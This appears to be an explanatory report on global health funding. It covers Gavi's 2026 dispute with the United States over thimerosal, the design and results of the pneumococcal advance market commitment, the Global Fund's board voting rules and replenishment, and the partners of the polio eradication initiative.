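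The United States no longer had its seat by January 2026. A Gavi spokesperson said in *Scoop* (Ravelo, 2026) that donors allocate seats by their commitments for each five-year period, and that the United States hadn't yet made one. CEPI has a similar rule for investors that miss payments. Such rules are fair to the donors who pay, and they give governments a reason to pledge. They also mean a donor in a serious dispute with a fund has to argue its case from outside.

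### The demand to remove thimerosal

On 28 January 2026 Reuters reported that the US administration wanted Gavi to phase out vaccines containing thimerosal, a preservative that is about half mercury by weight (*US conditions funding to global vaccine group Gavi on dropping mercury-based preservative*). A US official said the United States would give Gavi no new money until it had a plan and had started to carry it out. The official wouldn't say when the administration had made the request, so it may have come before the United States lost its seat.

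Thimerosal stops bacteria and fungi from growing in multi-dose vials, where each needle can introduce germs. Rich countries mostly use single-dose vials, which need no preservative but cost more and take up more refrigerator space. William Moss, a vaccine researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that poor countries don't have that space (*U.S. ultimatum to vaccine group*, 2026). About 14% of Gavi's vaccines contain thimerosal, including a widely used one that protects children against five diseases.

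Anti-vaccine groups, including one that Kennedy founded, have claimed for decades that thimerosal causes autism. Scientists have studied the question since the 1990s, and WHO says they have found no compelling evidence of a risk. The European Medicines Agency and the American Academy of Pediatrics also consider thimerosal safe. The US Food and Drug Administration, which is part of Kennedy's department, says studies have found no ill effects beyond minor reactions at the injection site. It compares the mercury in a dose to the amount in a small can of tuna, according to Health Policy Watch's *US Freezes All Funds to Gavi Over Vaccine Preservative Thimerosal*.

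The US official made a different argument, that Gavi should follow the practice of the United States, Canada and most of Europe. Those countries could give up thimerosal because they could afford single-dose vials. Giving poor children the same vaccines as rich children seems fair, but a ban without the money for new vials and refrigerators would leave some children with no vaccine at all, which is far more dangerous than a preservative with a long record of safe use.

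Gavi said it wanted the United States back as a donor, but its board would have to approve any change and would follow the scientific consensus. Gavi also couldn't easily judge vaccines by an American standard alone. It buys only vaccines that WHO's expert advisers recommend, from WHO-approved factories, and each country's own advisers must recommend them too.

### The agreement of July 2026

The US position started to soften in mid-2026. In May Gavi's chief executive, Sania Nishtar, said that Gavi was moving away from vaccines with thimerosal. In June Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said it was time to work with Gavi again. The $600 million was also due to expire on 30 September, according to the Washington Examiner's *Vaccine alliance Gavi sees $600 million in funding restored*.

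On 29 July the administration said it would release the full $600 million immediately. In return, according to HHS, Gavi had promised to "make every effort" to replace four kinds of vaccine containing thimerosal. The main change would be from the five-disease vaccine to a mercury-free one that also protects against polio. Gavi would also create a team to monitor research on vaccine safety.

The promise is weaker than the original demand. HHS gave no date for ending the use of thimerosal and accepted that manufacturers would have to expand production, countries adopt the new vaccines, and Gavi's board approve the changes. Gavi said it had been supporting the newer polio and meningitis combinations since 2023, but that a shortage of money had slowed it down (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *Gavi Welcomes Restoration of US Funding*). By that account, Gavi promised to expand work it already wanted to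 do.

The two sides also explain Gavi's other changes differently. HHS counts Gavi's staff cuts, its lower payments to WHO and the end of its routine COVID-19 vaccine programme among the reforms the United States had requested. When the board approved the cuts to staff and partners in 2025, Gavi presented them as a response to its smaller budget. Both accounts may be partly true, because the $300 million a year that the United States withheld reduced Gavi's budget.

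Gavi was probably right to accept. The replacement vaccines protect against more diseases, so children may benefit even though the American argument about safety was wrong. But parents may take the change as an admission that the old vaccines were harmful, while many health workers are still using them. Speeding up the change could also take money from more urgent work.

The agreement shows that the board seat mattered little in this dispute. One vote in 27 could not have forced Gavi to change its vaccines. The United States got a commitment on thimerosal when it no longer had that vote, by withholding money that Congress had set aside for Gavi.

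The administration also insisted that none of its money reach WHO through Gavi, so Gavi spent the American money on vaccines and paid WHO from other donors' contributions. This condition changes very little as long as the other donors give enough to cover the payments to WHO, just as an earmark changes little when the board would have bought the same thing anyway.

HHS said the United States "expects to resume its place" on the board. The donors' rule would require the other governments to decide whether $600 million for two past budgets counts as a commitment for 2026 to 2030. HHS promised nothing further and said future support would depend on Gavi's progress, so Gavi can face the same threat every year.

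### Fewer staff and more choice for countries

Gavi asked for $11.9 billion for 2026 to 2030. Donors pledged more than $9 billion at the June 2025 summit, and that December the board settled on a plan for about $10 billion. The budget later rose to $10.2 billion. By July 2026 Gavi counted $9.3 billion as secured, but donors had signed agreements for only $2.7 billion of it.

The board cut Gavi's staff from 643 to 440, according to Health Policy Watch's *Gavi Cuts Staff and Support to WHO and UNICEF*. The board also cut $200 million from the forecast for emergency vaccine stockpiles and halved a $200 million reserve for unexpected vaccine costs (Gavi, 2025). A joint task force was looking at closer ties with the Global Fund, which pays for work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria.

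Gavi also lowered the limit on its support for malaria vaccines from 85% to 70% of the population in areas with moderate or high transmission. Countries already above 70% will lose some support in 2027 and 2028. Reuters' Rigby reported that malaria is likely to be a priority for the $600 million from the United States, though the board will decide how to use it.

Gavi still plans to spend 15% more than before in fragile and conflict-affected places, and in July 2026 the board kept its targets of reaching 500 million children and preventing 8 to 9 million deaths, according to Gavi (2026). Both targets are higher than Gavi's results for the previous five years, when it reached 351 million children and estimated that it had helped to prevent 7.8 million deaths.

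The board also gave countries more control. Nearly 90% of the money for buying vaccines now goes into budgets that Gavi sets for each country in advance. Previously, countries applied when they were ready, which favoured those that applied quickly. A health minister can now see what Gavi will provide over five years and decide, for example, whether to prioritise a malaria campaign over a new vaccine against another disease.

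Gavi describes this as "full control", which slightly overstates it. Gavi still expects countries to keep up the main childhood vaccines, and its board decides how much each country gets. The reform also came with a smaller budget, so ministers are now responsible for choosing what to cut. But they know far more than a board in Geneva about which children their clinics are missing, and they are likely to think harder about a decision when they have to live with the results.

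Gavi may find it harder to bargain for low prices under the new system. Manufacturers offer better terms when they can predict large orders, and Gavi's staff have warned that the country budgets make demand less certain. The change from thimerosal also depends on predictable demand, because Gavi needs to assure manufacturers of large orders for the newer vaccine while leaving each country free to decide how it spends its budget.

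## Advance market commitments for vaccines

Before they pay for a factory, vaccine makers want to know that somebody will buy their doses. An advance market commitment (AMC), a form of pull funding, is a binding promise to subsidise purchases of a future product that meets specified standards. Gavi ran the first one, for vaccines against pneumococcus. WHO estimated in 2007 that this bacterium, the main cause of severe pneumonia, killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries.

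### Why companies invest too little

Suppose a company could spend $300 million on a factory and then make 100 million doses for poor countries at a cost of $2 each. It needs $5 a dose to break even. Once the factory is running, a large buyer can offer $3. The company will accept, because it has already spent the $300 million and earns $1 on every dose, but it loses $200 million overall. A company that foresees this won't build the factory, even if the buyer would have paid $5 rather than go without the vaccine.

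Economists call this a hold-up problem. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) models a company that invests first and bargains with a donor afterwards. Because the company expects to lose part of its return in the bargaining, it builds too small a factory or never develops the vaccine.

Under an advance market commitment (AMC), donors promise a company, before it invests, that they will subsidize each dose of its vaccine. In return, the company agrees to sell the vaccine at a low price once the subsidy runs out. The subsidy lets the company recover its investment early, and the price agreement means countries don't have to fear a price rise after they adopt the vaccine.

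Michael Kremer, an economist who later won a Nobel prize, developed the idea from about 2000 and set it out in a 2004 book with Rachel Glennerster. They were thinking of diseases such as malaria, for which no good vaccine existed. The Gates Foundation then funded a working group at the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, which published a detailed proposal in 2005.

### Choosing a vaccine that was nearly ready

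Italy's finance minister, Giulio Tremonti, took the proposal to the G7 countries in December 2005 with a list of six candidate diseases. Two months later, a committee of 13 independent experts chose pneumococcus, partly because a pneumococcal AMC would quickly show whether the approach worked. The committee also recommended a second AMC, for malaria, to test the approach on vaccines in early development. This account comes from *Pneumococcal Advance Market Commitment* (Cernuschi, Furrer and colleagues, 2011), a review written mostly by Gavi staff.

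The donors wanted a decision before the 2006 G8 summit, so the groups making the case for each disease had about four weeks. Some observers thought the process favoured late-stage vaccines, which had more and better data.

Politics may already favour vaccines that are close to completion. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, point out that a company with a nearly finished product has a strong reason to lobby for it, while a politician gets little credit for a vaccine that arrives after he or she has left office. They suggest launching several AMCs together, some for quick results and others for distant goals.

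### How the pilot paid companies

Six donors pledged $1.5 billion in February 2007. The table gives their shares according to Gavi's *How the pneumococcal AMC works*.

| Donor | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Italy | $635 million |
| Britain | $485 million |
| Canada | $200 million |
| Russia | $80 million |
| Norway | $50 million |
| Gates Foundation | $50 million |

Elsewhere, Gavi values Italy's contribution at €450 million, or $555 million. The exchange rate probably explains the difference.

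A company that wanted some of this money had to promise to supply a certain number of doses every year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 each. Gavi and the recipient countries would pay that price. The AMC fund would add another $3.50 for each of the early doses, bringing the company's total to $7 a dose. The company's share of the fund depended on how much it promised to supply toward the target of 200 million doses a year.

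In March 2010 GSK and Pfizer each agreed to supply 30 million doses a year. The table shows what one of these contracts was worth at the full price of $3.50 a dose, ignoring inflation and later price cuts.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the target | 30 million ÷ 200 million | 15% |
| Share of the fund | 15% of $1.5 billion | $225 million |
| Doses that earn the supplement | $225 million ÷ $3.50 | About 64 million |
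| Doses over ten years | 30 million × 10 | 300 million |
| Ordinary payments | 300 million × $3.50 | $1,050 million |
| Total | $1,050 million + $225 million | $1,275 million |
| Average price | $1,275 million ÷ 300 million | $4.25 a dose |

The original design would have paid the subsidy on every dose until the fund ran out. A company with no competitors could then have kept its factory small, supplied 30 million doses a year, and collected the whole fund over about 14 years. Under the pilot's formula, the same company could get only $225 million unless it promised more doses.

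The companies still carried most of the risk that countries wouldn't order the vaccine. The purchase guarantee covered only 45% of one year's promised supply, which for GSK and Pfizer meant 13.5 million doses each, out of the 300 million each had promised in total. India accounted for about a third of expected demand, but it didn't adopt the vaccine until 2017, and then only in a few states.

### Who had power, and when

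The donors had most of their influence before anyone signed a contract. Some governments liked the idea of an AMC but stayed out because of the choice of disease. The six donors that joined spent more than two years settling the terms with Gavi and the World Bank, and held weekly calls. According to Cernuschi and colleagues, politics affected even technical questions because donors worried about seeming to favour big drug companies.

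After the donors signed the agreements in June 2009, other bodies applied the rules. WHO had written the product standard. An independent committee of 11 people approved it, decided which vaccines met it and ruled on requests for higher prices. UNICEF compared the companies' bids, and each country decided whether to order.

A company therefore didn't have to persuade a donor that its scientific approach was the most promising, as applicants to Grand Challenges did. UNICEF still had some discretion, since it weighed price, countries' preferences and security of supply. The independent committee had less to do than planned, because WHO's ordinary approval process already covered nearly all of the standard. Cernuschi and colleagues suggested that a future committee could deal only with price changes.

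The agreement also protected companies if a donor left. The World Bank put the $1.5 billion on its own balance sheet and promised to pay Gavi even if a donor paid late or defaulted. But the ordinary $3.50 payments had no similar guarantee and depended on Gavi's regular fundraising.

Those payments were potentially much larger than the AMC fund. Two hundred million doses a year for ten years would cost $7 billion at $3.50 each, and the poorest countries paid only $0.20 a dose. Pneumococcal vaccines accounted for about 43% of Gavi's vaccine spending from 2016 to 2020, according to *Development strategy and lessons learned for a 10-valent pneumococcal conjugate vaccine (PNEUMOSIL®)*. Gavi would surely have bought some of these vaccines anyway, but the AMC gave six donors considerable influence over a budget that many others contributed to.

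The Gates Foundation supplied only 3% of the fund. Its earlier grant to the working group may have mattered more, because that group turned an academic idea into a proposal finance ministers could adopt.

### What the pilot achieved

Sixty of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccine by 2016, and yearly deliveries had passed 160 million doses. By 2018, nearly half of the children in the eligible countries were getting all three doses, a higher rate than in the rest of the world. Kremer, Levin and Snyder estimate a total of more than 150 million children immunised and 700,000 lives saved.

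Poor countries also got the newer version of the vaccine sooner than they had got the first. In the programme's first three years, high-income countries with the newer version outnumbered low-income ones by about two to one, compared with nearly nine to one for the first version, according to *Global Financing and Long-Term Technical Assistance for Multidrug-Resistant Tuberculosis*.

The vaccine saved an estimated 700,000 lives, but nobody knows how many of those children would have received it without the AMC, since Gavi could have bought pneumococcal vaccines in the ordinary way. Kremer and colleagues accept this, but argue that the vaccine was such good value that even a small chance of speeding it up would have justified the AMC. At the initial prices, the vaccine cost about $83 per year of healthy life saved.

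They also compare the pneumococcal vaccine with the vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Gavi bought the rotavirus vaccine over a similar period without an AMC. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine, and shortages were less severe. They calculate that 67 million fewer children would have received the pneumococcal vaccine if it had spread as slowly as the rotavirus vaccine.

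This is useful evidence, but it compares only two vaccines, which came from different factories and may have had different production problems. *Unjournal evals advance market commitments* describes such estimates as "spreadsheet empirics". Kremer, Levin and Snyder also helped design the pilot, so they had an interest in its success. The AMC probably sped up vaccination, but the figure of 67 million is much too precise to rely on.

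### Whether the money went to the wrong companies

Donald Light, a professor of health care systems, served on the working group but refused to endorse its report. In *Making Practical Markets for Vaccines*, Light (2005) argued that an AMC was a poor way to pay for early research, because only large companies could afford to wait a decade for their money and competition for a big prize would encourage scientists to keep secrets. He also thought nobody could set a fair price for a vaccine that didn't exist yet.

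Light did think that AMCs could work well for existing or late-stage vaccines. The donors then chose a late-stage vaccine, which avoided many of his objections. But GSK and Pfizer had already developed their vaccines for rich countries, and brought them to market just before the AMC started, according to *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*. Critics asked why donors should reward the companies for work they had already done.

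Kremer and colleagues reply that the pilot's main aim was to increase production capacity. A company that has developed a vaccine for rich countries must still decide whether to build a factory large enough to supply poor ones, and buyers can push the price down once the factory is built. This is a good answer, because the pilot paid companies in proportion to the supply they promised. But it also means we can't learn from the pilot whether an AMC would draw companies into early research, which was the original idea behind AMCs.

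Light criticised the pilot again in 2011, in the journal *Human Vaccines*. The president of PATH, a health non-profit, replied that there was "simply no justification" for making poor children wait for cheaper vaccines (PATH, 2011). PATH was helping companies in India and China to develop cheaper vaccines, so it had less reason than most to defend the expensive ones.

### Whether $3.50 was too much

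Some activists argued that $3.50 a dose was more than the vaccine cost to make. According to Kremer and colleagues, the relevant figure was the lowest price the companies would accept, which the donors didn't know. A company also has to recover the cost of its factory, and it may fear that a low price in Africa will lead richer countries to demand one too.

Offering too little could have been a far worse mistake than offering too much. Kremer and colleagues estimate when a price of $2 would have been better than $3.50, assuming the companies were certain to accept $3.50. The answer depends on what else the donors could have done with the savings.

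| Cost of saving a year of healthy life by other means | Highest risk of refusal at which $2 is still better |
|---|---|
| $1,638 | 1.5% |
| $500 | 5.4% |
| $150 | 25.4% |

The first row supports the higher price, since few donors could have been 98.5% sure that the companies would accept $2. The last row is much less clear, because Gavi specialises in cheap ways to save children's lives and its alternatives may well have been closer to $150 than to $1,638.

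Both companies stayed in the programme after the price fell to $2.90, and Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one would probably have accepted less from the start. The donors had offered every company the same terms, although the two companies' costs differed. Separate contracts might have saved money, but the donors feared accusations of favouritism. They also relied on the companies for cost data, which gave the companies a reason to exaggerate their costs.

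More competition could have brought the price down sooner, but GSK and Pfizer were the only suppliers until the Serum Institute of India qualified in 2019. The Serum Institute was reportedly offering its vaccine to poor countries for $2 a dose. The AMC still had $262 million uncommitted, which may have encouraged the company to enter, although it had also received push funding.

### When donors can describe a product in advance

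The pilot worked partly because WHO's experts could write a detailed standard for the vaccine they wanted, covering effectiveness, safety, the dose schedule and even packaging. They could do this because an earlier pneumococcal vaccine was already in use in rich countries and newer ones were in late trials.

Even then, they couldn't be sure that a vaccine that met the standard would stay as useful over ten years, because vaccination against some strains of pneumococcus can let others spread. A vaccine that targeted proteins shared by many strains might have solved this problem, but scientists knew too little about that kind of vaccine to write a standard for it.

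When a product is still many years away, donors run a higher risk of paying for something that meets the standard but that nobody wants. For example, if scientists wiped out the mosquitoes that carry malaria, even an excellent malaria vaccine would be useless. Under Kremer's design, countries therefore pay a small part of the price. If they don't want the product, they won't order it, and the donors keep their money.

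But even a small charge can deter a country that needs the vaccine, so charging makes less sense when donors already know that the product is good. Kremer and colleagues estimate that full participation by India would have increased the number of children immunised by 2018 by about 53%. They think abolishing the $0.20 charge would have been worthwhile for even a 9% chance of securing India's full participation.

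Products far from market also need much larger commitments, because most candidates fail and the successful ones take years. *Valuing Pharmaceutical Drug Innovations* (2022) estimates that donors would have to add about $109 million to the commitment for an immune disease, or $469 million for heart disease, to make a drug project worth $10 million more to a company at the discovery stage. A $10 million grant would be far cheaper if the donor could tell which projects deserved it, but a donor who can't has more reason to pay for results.

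*Market-driven, value-based, advance commitment (MVAC)* proposes a more flexible standard for a new tuberculosis treatment. The countries that would buy the treatment would decide what it should do, with advice from experts, and a treatment that met only part of the standard would earn a lower price. This reduces the risk that a company gets nothing for a useful drug that narrowly misses the target, but it also gives the company and the buyers more to argue about.

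### Later commitments

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Gavi planned to move about $177.5 million from the pneumococcal AMC to COVAX's purchase fund, according to Health Policy Watch's *US$ 8.8 Billion Pledged for Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance*. The US government made an advance commitment to a single company, agreeing to pay Pfizer $2 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorised its vaccine.

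In June 2024 Gavi formally established the African Vaccine Manufacturing Accelerator, as allAfrica reported. Donors committed about $1.2 billion, mostly by redirecting COVID-19 money, according to DevelopmentAid's *Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance unveils plans for next 5-year period*. Germany promised $318 million, the European Commission $233 million and the Gates Foundation $10 million.

The pneumococcal AMC paid for capacity wherever a company chose to build it, whereas the new fund is meant to expand manufacturing in Africa. India's export restrictions in 2021 showed why location matters. But new factories may have higher costs than the Serum Institute, and a health minister with a fixed budget from Gavi has good reason to buy the cheapest suitable vaccine. The fund may therefore have to keep paying the difference until African producers can compete.

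*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes AMCs for research by AI systems, in the form of bounties written as software. If the software paid out automatically, donors' promises could be more credible. But donors would still have to describe the result they wanted in advance, and automatic payment would make mistakes in that description harder to correct.

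## The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria

The Global Fund, which began in 2002, collects money from donors and grants it to poorer countries to fight AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Unlike an advance market commitment, it pays for three-year plans that the countries propose. It supplies nearly two thirds of all international funding for tuberculosis programmes, more than half for malaria and more than a quarter for HIV, according to Human Rights Watch's *Donor nation cuts to global health financing affect millions* (2026).

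### Who pays

Governments supply most of the Global Fund's money. The figures in the table come from its *Pledges and Contributions* (2026), which covers data to 11 November 2026. They exclude debt swaps and a separate subsidy for malaria drugs.

| Donor | Paid since the start | Share | Pledged for 2026–2028 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $29.4 billion | 34.8% | $4.6 billion | 36.3% |
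| Other governments and public bodies | $50.0 billion | 59.0% | $6.7 billion | 53.1% |
| Gates Foundation | $3.9 billion | 4.6% | $0.9 billion | 7.2% |
| Companies and other private donors | $1.3 billion | 1.6% | $0.4 billion | 3.4% |

Nearly half of the $1.3 billion in the last row came through (RED), a brand whose partner companies donate part of their earnings from certain products. Chevron gave $60 million, the most of any single company.

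### Two groups of ten

Under the Global Fund's bylaws, as amended in May 2022, the board has 20 voting members in two groups (Global Fund, 2022). The donor group has eight seats for governments, one for foundations and one for companies. The implementer group, which represents the people who receive and use the money, has seven seats for developing countries, two for non-governmental organisations and one for people affected by the diseases. The board tries to reach consensus, but any voting member can call for a vote. To pass, a motion then needs the votes of two thirds of the members present in each group.

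If everyone attends, that means seven votes out of ten on each side. Suppose the board is deciding whether to move money from middle-income countries to the poorest ones.

| Donor group in favour | Implementer group in favour | Total in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 16 of 20 (80%) | Fails |
| 6 | 10 | 16 of 20 (80%) | Fails |
| 7 | 7 | 14 of 20 (70%) | Passes |

A donor's voting power doesn't depend on how much it contributes. The United States and the foundation seat have one vote each, and either would need three allies in the donor group to block a motion. Recipient countries have much more power at the Global Fund than at Gavi, where they can't block anything on their own.

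The board can also approve a motion without a vote unless enough members object. Four objectors in either group can stop an ordinary motion, but stopping a proposal to refuse funding takes four in each group. A refusal would therefore go through even if all ten implementers and three donors opposed it. Aidspan, a Global Fund watchdog, describes two refusals that stood because too few delegations objected, ending funding for a tuberculosis grant in Sri Lanka and an HIV grant in Zanzibar. So the implementers' veto protects them better against a new policy than against the loss of a grant.

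### From a country's proposal to payment

The founders wanted the Global Fund to finance programmes without running them and to follow each country's own plans, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Governance Handbook* (2012). The table traces an invented $50 million malaria grant.

| Step | Who decides | What a donor government can do |
|---|---|---|
| The country learns how much it can apply for | The board | Vote on how to divide the money |
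| A national committee writes the proposal | Officials, non-profits and people affected by malaria | Often take part in the committee |
| The Technical Review Panel assesses it | Independent experts whom the board appoints | Nothing directly |
| The board approves the grant | Both voting groups | Object, with three allies |
| The secretariat signs an agreement and pays out the money | The secretariat | Pay its own pledge late |

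Governments cannot earmark their contributions for particular countries or programmes, according to the Global Fund's *Government and Public Donors*. A minister who wants more bed nets in Mozambique can have an official argue for them in Mozambique's committee, but cannot insist on them. Some governments keep a little control by holding back part of their pledge to spend on technical assistance themselves.

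Private donors have more freedom to choose what their money funds. The Gates Foundation adds programme-specific pledges to its core contribution, for projects it funds alongside the Global Fund, according to the Global Fund's *Gates Foundation* page. In February 2026 the Global Fund's board set aside $260 million for what it calls catalytic investments, such as bringing new products to market and expanding regional manufacturing. Another $306 million of private money is earmarked for the same purpose, the Global Fund announced. Private donors therefore supply more than half of the combined $566 million, although they account for only about a tenth of all pledges.

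### The corruption findings

In 2010 the Global Fund's inspector general, who reports to the board, not the secretariat, found that people handling grants in several African countries had stolen or misspent money. The findings became a scandal in the press in early 2011, and some donor governments, including Germany and Sweden, held back payments.

The Global Fund cut grants in 2012. It also brought in new leadership, reduced its staff and began to redesign how it made grants, according to Devex's *On the agenda*. Meanwhile, the Gates Foundation gave it a promissory note for $750 million, which immediately increased the amount the Fund could spend. Devex called the note a "show of faith". Unlike a government minister, the foundation did not have to defend the gift to voters.

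Most of the governments resumed their funding. Public donors paid $9.5 billion for 2011 to 2013, up from $8.9 billion for the previous three years, and Germany and Sweden paid their pledges for the period in full. Ireland, Italy and Spain paid nothing for those years, but all three were in financial trouble, so corruption may not have been the reason.

Aidspan's *Options for Reforming the Global Fund Board* praises the board's response to the crisis but argues that better routine work before 2011 might have prevented it. This seems fair, because the voting rule lets either side block a bad decision but doesn't require anyone to check what happens to the money afterwards.

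### The American limit

The 2003 US law that authorised PEPFAR, the American government's own HIV programme, limited US contributions to 33% of the Global Fund's total from all donors, and later laws renewed the limit. The United States can therefore give at most 49 cents for every dollar from everyone else, which gives other donors a reason to contribute more.

Other donors pledged $9.8 billion for 2023 to 2025. If the limit applied to those years alone, the United States could have given about $4.8 billion. It had pledged $6 billion, so the last $1.2 billion would have depended on other donors giving more than they had pledged.

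By November 2026 the United States had paid only $3.1 billion of that pledge, below even the $4.8 billion. The law set a maximum for the American contribution but no minimum, so once the administration was paying less than the maximum, an extra dollar from France or Japan no longer brought in any more American money. Like DNDi's 25% rule, the law also lowers the maximum when other donors give less.

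### Cuts to grants already awarded

The Global Fund awards three-year grants before donors have paid all the money they pledged. In 2025, with payments running late, it cut about $1.4 billion from grants it had already awarded. By the end of March 2026 it had received 86% of the pledges for 2023 to 2025, after adjustments, according to the Global Fund's *Update on Resource Mobilization and the Eighth Replenishment* (2026). At the same stage of the two previous rounds, it had received 92% and 95%.

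The implementers' veto was of little use here, because it lets them block a motion but not make a donor pay. The seven largest donors have provided an average of 82% of the funding over the last three rounds, according to Donor Tracker's *From pledges to impact*, so one late payer can affect clinics in dozens of countries. The Gates Foundation has been much more reliable than the US government, and has paid more than 99% of what it pledged up to 2025.

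### The latest replenishment

The Global Fund asked donors for $18 billion for 2026 to 2028. They had pledged $11.34 billion by the end of a summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, including an unexpected $4.6 billion from the United States (Devex, *Global Fund raised $11.34 billion with a surprising US pledge*). Later pledges brought the total to $12.64 billion in February 2026, $5.36 billion short of the request.

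The table shows how some of the largest pledges changed.

| Donor | 2023–2025 | 2026–2028 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $6.0 billion | $4.6 billion | −23% |
| Germany | €1.2 billion | €1.0 billion | −17% |
| Britain | £1.0 billion | £850 million | −15% |
| Gates Foundation | $927 million | $912 million | −2% |
| France | €1.6 billion | €660 million | −59% |
| Japan | $1.08 billion | $516 million | −52% |

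The Global Fund puts the overall fall in pledges at 14%, measured against an adjusted total for the previous round. The fall is about 20% when measured against the pledges in the Fund's own ledger. Some smaller donors pledged more, including Spain, Ireland and India, and South Africa doubled its pledge to $26.6 million.

With less money, the board decided to concentrate on the poorest countries with the most disease. Sassmannshausen (2026), in *Global Fund Appoints Mark Dybul As Executive Director*, reports that it approved $10.78 billion for country grants from 2027 to 2029, and that 61 disease programmes in 35 countries are due to move to domestic funding. Friends of the Global Fight (2026), an American advocacy group, counts only 52 programmes that have made this change so far. Mark Dybul, who takes over as executive director in early 2027, thinks countries have 12 to 18 months to get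 the transition right. The early rounds of the Avahan handover in India suggest that this is not much time, even for one programme moving to a government that had promised to pay.

Aidspan's *54th Global Fund Board meeting* attributes the faster transition partly to "the weight of the United States", and warns that the faster pace could shift risk onto African countries and weaken services for the groups most exposed to HIV. The United States has only one vote, so it couldn't have imposed the policy alone. If the board voted, at least two thirds of the implementers present must have accepted the policy, but with so much less money to divide, they may not have had a better option.

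### Counting the lives saved

The Global Fund (2025) claims to have saved 70 million lives. UA.News' *Dr. Mark Dybul to lead the Global Fund from 2027* reports that the figure had reached 72 million by October 2026 and that combined deaths from the three diseases had fallen by 63%.

Such estimates compare the actual number of deaths with the number modelled for a scenario without prevention and treatment. The main objection is that they cover entire national programmes, including the parts that governments and other donors pay for.

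Suppose a country had 4,000 AIDS deaths in a year but would have had 10,000 without treatment, and the Global Fund paid for a quarter of the treatment programme. The programme saved 6,000 lives, and one reasonable estimate of the Global Fund's share is a quarter of that, or 1,500. If the government would have replaced half of the Global Fund's money, the Fund's contribution might be only 750. But if the Fund paid for the drugs, and the clinics could have done nothing without them, its contribution could be close to 6,000.

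Dividing the $84.7 billion that donors have paid by 72 million lives gives less than $1,200 per life, which understates the cost because it counts everyone's results but only the Global Fund's costs.

Claims about prices have a similar problem. Friends of the Global Fight says a year of HIV treatment now costs $35, down from around $10,000 when the Global Fund began, and credits the Fund's bulk buying. That surely helped, but so did competition from Indian generic drug makers. Simple counts are easier to trust. For example, the Global Fund (2026) reports that 49,000 people had received lenacapavir, a new drug that prevents HIV, by the end of June 2026 in the nine countries that had launched it.

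The Global Fund has probably saved many millions of lives, given how much of the world's malaria and tuberculosis funding it supplies. The figure of 72 million lives saved is better evidence of what all funders' spending achieved together than of the Fund's own effect.

### Whether to merge with Gavi

Gavi and the Global Fund are both based in Geneva, share many donors and often work in the same places. In Nigeria, Gavi helped officials vaccinate children while the Global Fund helped them give bed nets to the parents. In the past, the two might have used separate staff, data, supply chains and even warehouses for this work, their leaders told Reuters in an interview carried by GDN Online in 2025.

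A January 2026 proposal for consolidation was meant to save money, partly by shrinking the "expensive Geneva presence". Pete Baker of the Center for Global Development told Healthbeat that one institution could be more efficient and better at building health systems, but that a merger would take a great deal of time (*Consolidation may be the answer to more austere global health funding*, 2026). The Center has also suggested that donors tie their pledges to reform targets and send the money elsewhere if the two organisations miss them.

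Results UK's *the case for consolidating some donor activities* (2026) favours a partial merger. The two organisations would combine their supply chains and their funding for health systems, but keep separate control of vaccine policy and disease grants. This would achieve much of the saving from bulk buying without disrupting the specialists.

Keeping the Global Fund and Gavi separate can also stop a donor's dispute with one from harming the other. In November 2025, the United States pledged $4.6 billion to the Global Fund while refusing to pay Gavi. If the two had been one organisation, a quarrel over vaccine safety could have held up HIV drugs and bed nets as well. A merged organisation might have been harder for the United States to abandon, but relying on that would have been risky.

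The boards would also have to agree on a voting system, and implementers might lose the veto they have at the Global Fund. If all ten implementers attended, four of them could use that veto to block the merger.

In December 2025, Gavi's board and two Global Fund committees told staff to "deprioritize any form of structural integration or merger", according to the Global Fund. The following month, Gavi's chief executive, Sania Nishtar, still said that "anything is theoretically possible" (Devex, *Gavi reforms put countries in the driver's seat*, 2026). She has since argued for merging operations inside countries instead (Gavi, 2026). Dybul also opposes mergers in Geneva and wants to concentrate on countries' own health systems (Sassmannshausen, *Dismissing Geneva Mergers, Global Fund's Dybul Wants To Focus On Country Capacity*, 2026).

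By November 2026 a joint task force was preparing its first plan for reforming the wider system of global health organisations. Researchers and non-profits at a Geneva conference objected that administrative changes ignored the collapse in funding (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *Global Health Architecture*). Their objection is reasonable because sharing offices and warehouses could not save anything close to the $5.36 billion that the Global Fund failed to raise.

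## The Global Polio Eradication Initiative

The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI) has a single goal, to wipe out a virus that can paralyse children for life. Its partners first hoped to achieve this by 2000, and they plan to close the initiative once they succeed. The Global Fund's donors, by contrast, may have to fight AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria for decades.

### The partners and what they contribute

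In 1988 the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member governments, resolved to eradicate polio, which was then paralysing an estimated 350,000 children a year. WHO's first partners were Rotary International, a network of volunteer service clubs that was already raising money for polio vaccine; UNICEF, the UN children's agency; and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

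The Gates Foundation became a major donor later. It gave $23 million in 2007, $330 million in 2009 and $546 million in 2024, about half of that year's total, according to GPEI's *Contributions to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative, 1985-2024* (2025). Gavi became the sixth partner in 2019.

| Partner | Main role | Money up to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| WHO | Leads the programme and tracks the virus | $0.2 billion |
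| UNICEF | Buys vaccine and works to win parents' trust | $0.3 billion |
| Rotary | Volunteers, fundraising and lobbying | $2.8 billion |
| CDC | Laboratories and disease specialists | Part of $4.8 billion from the US government |
| Gates Foundation | Money | $6.2 billion |
| Gavi | Vaccines for routine programmes | $0.2 billion |

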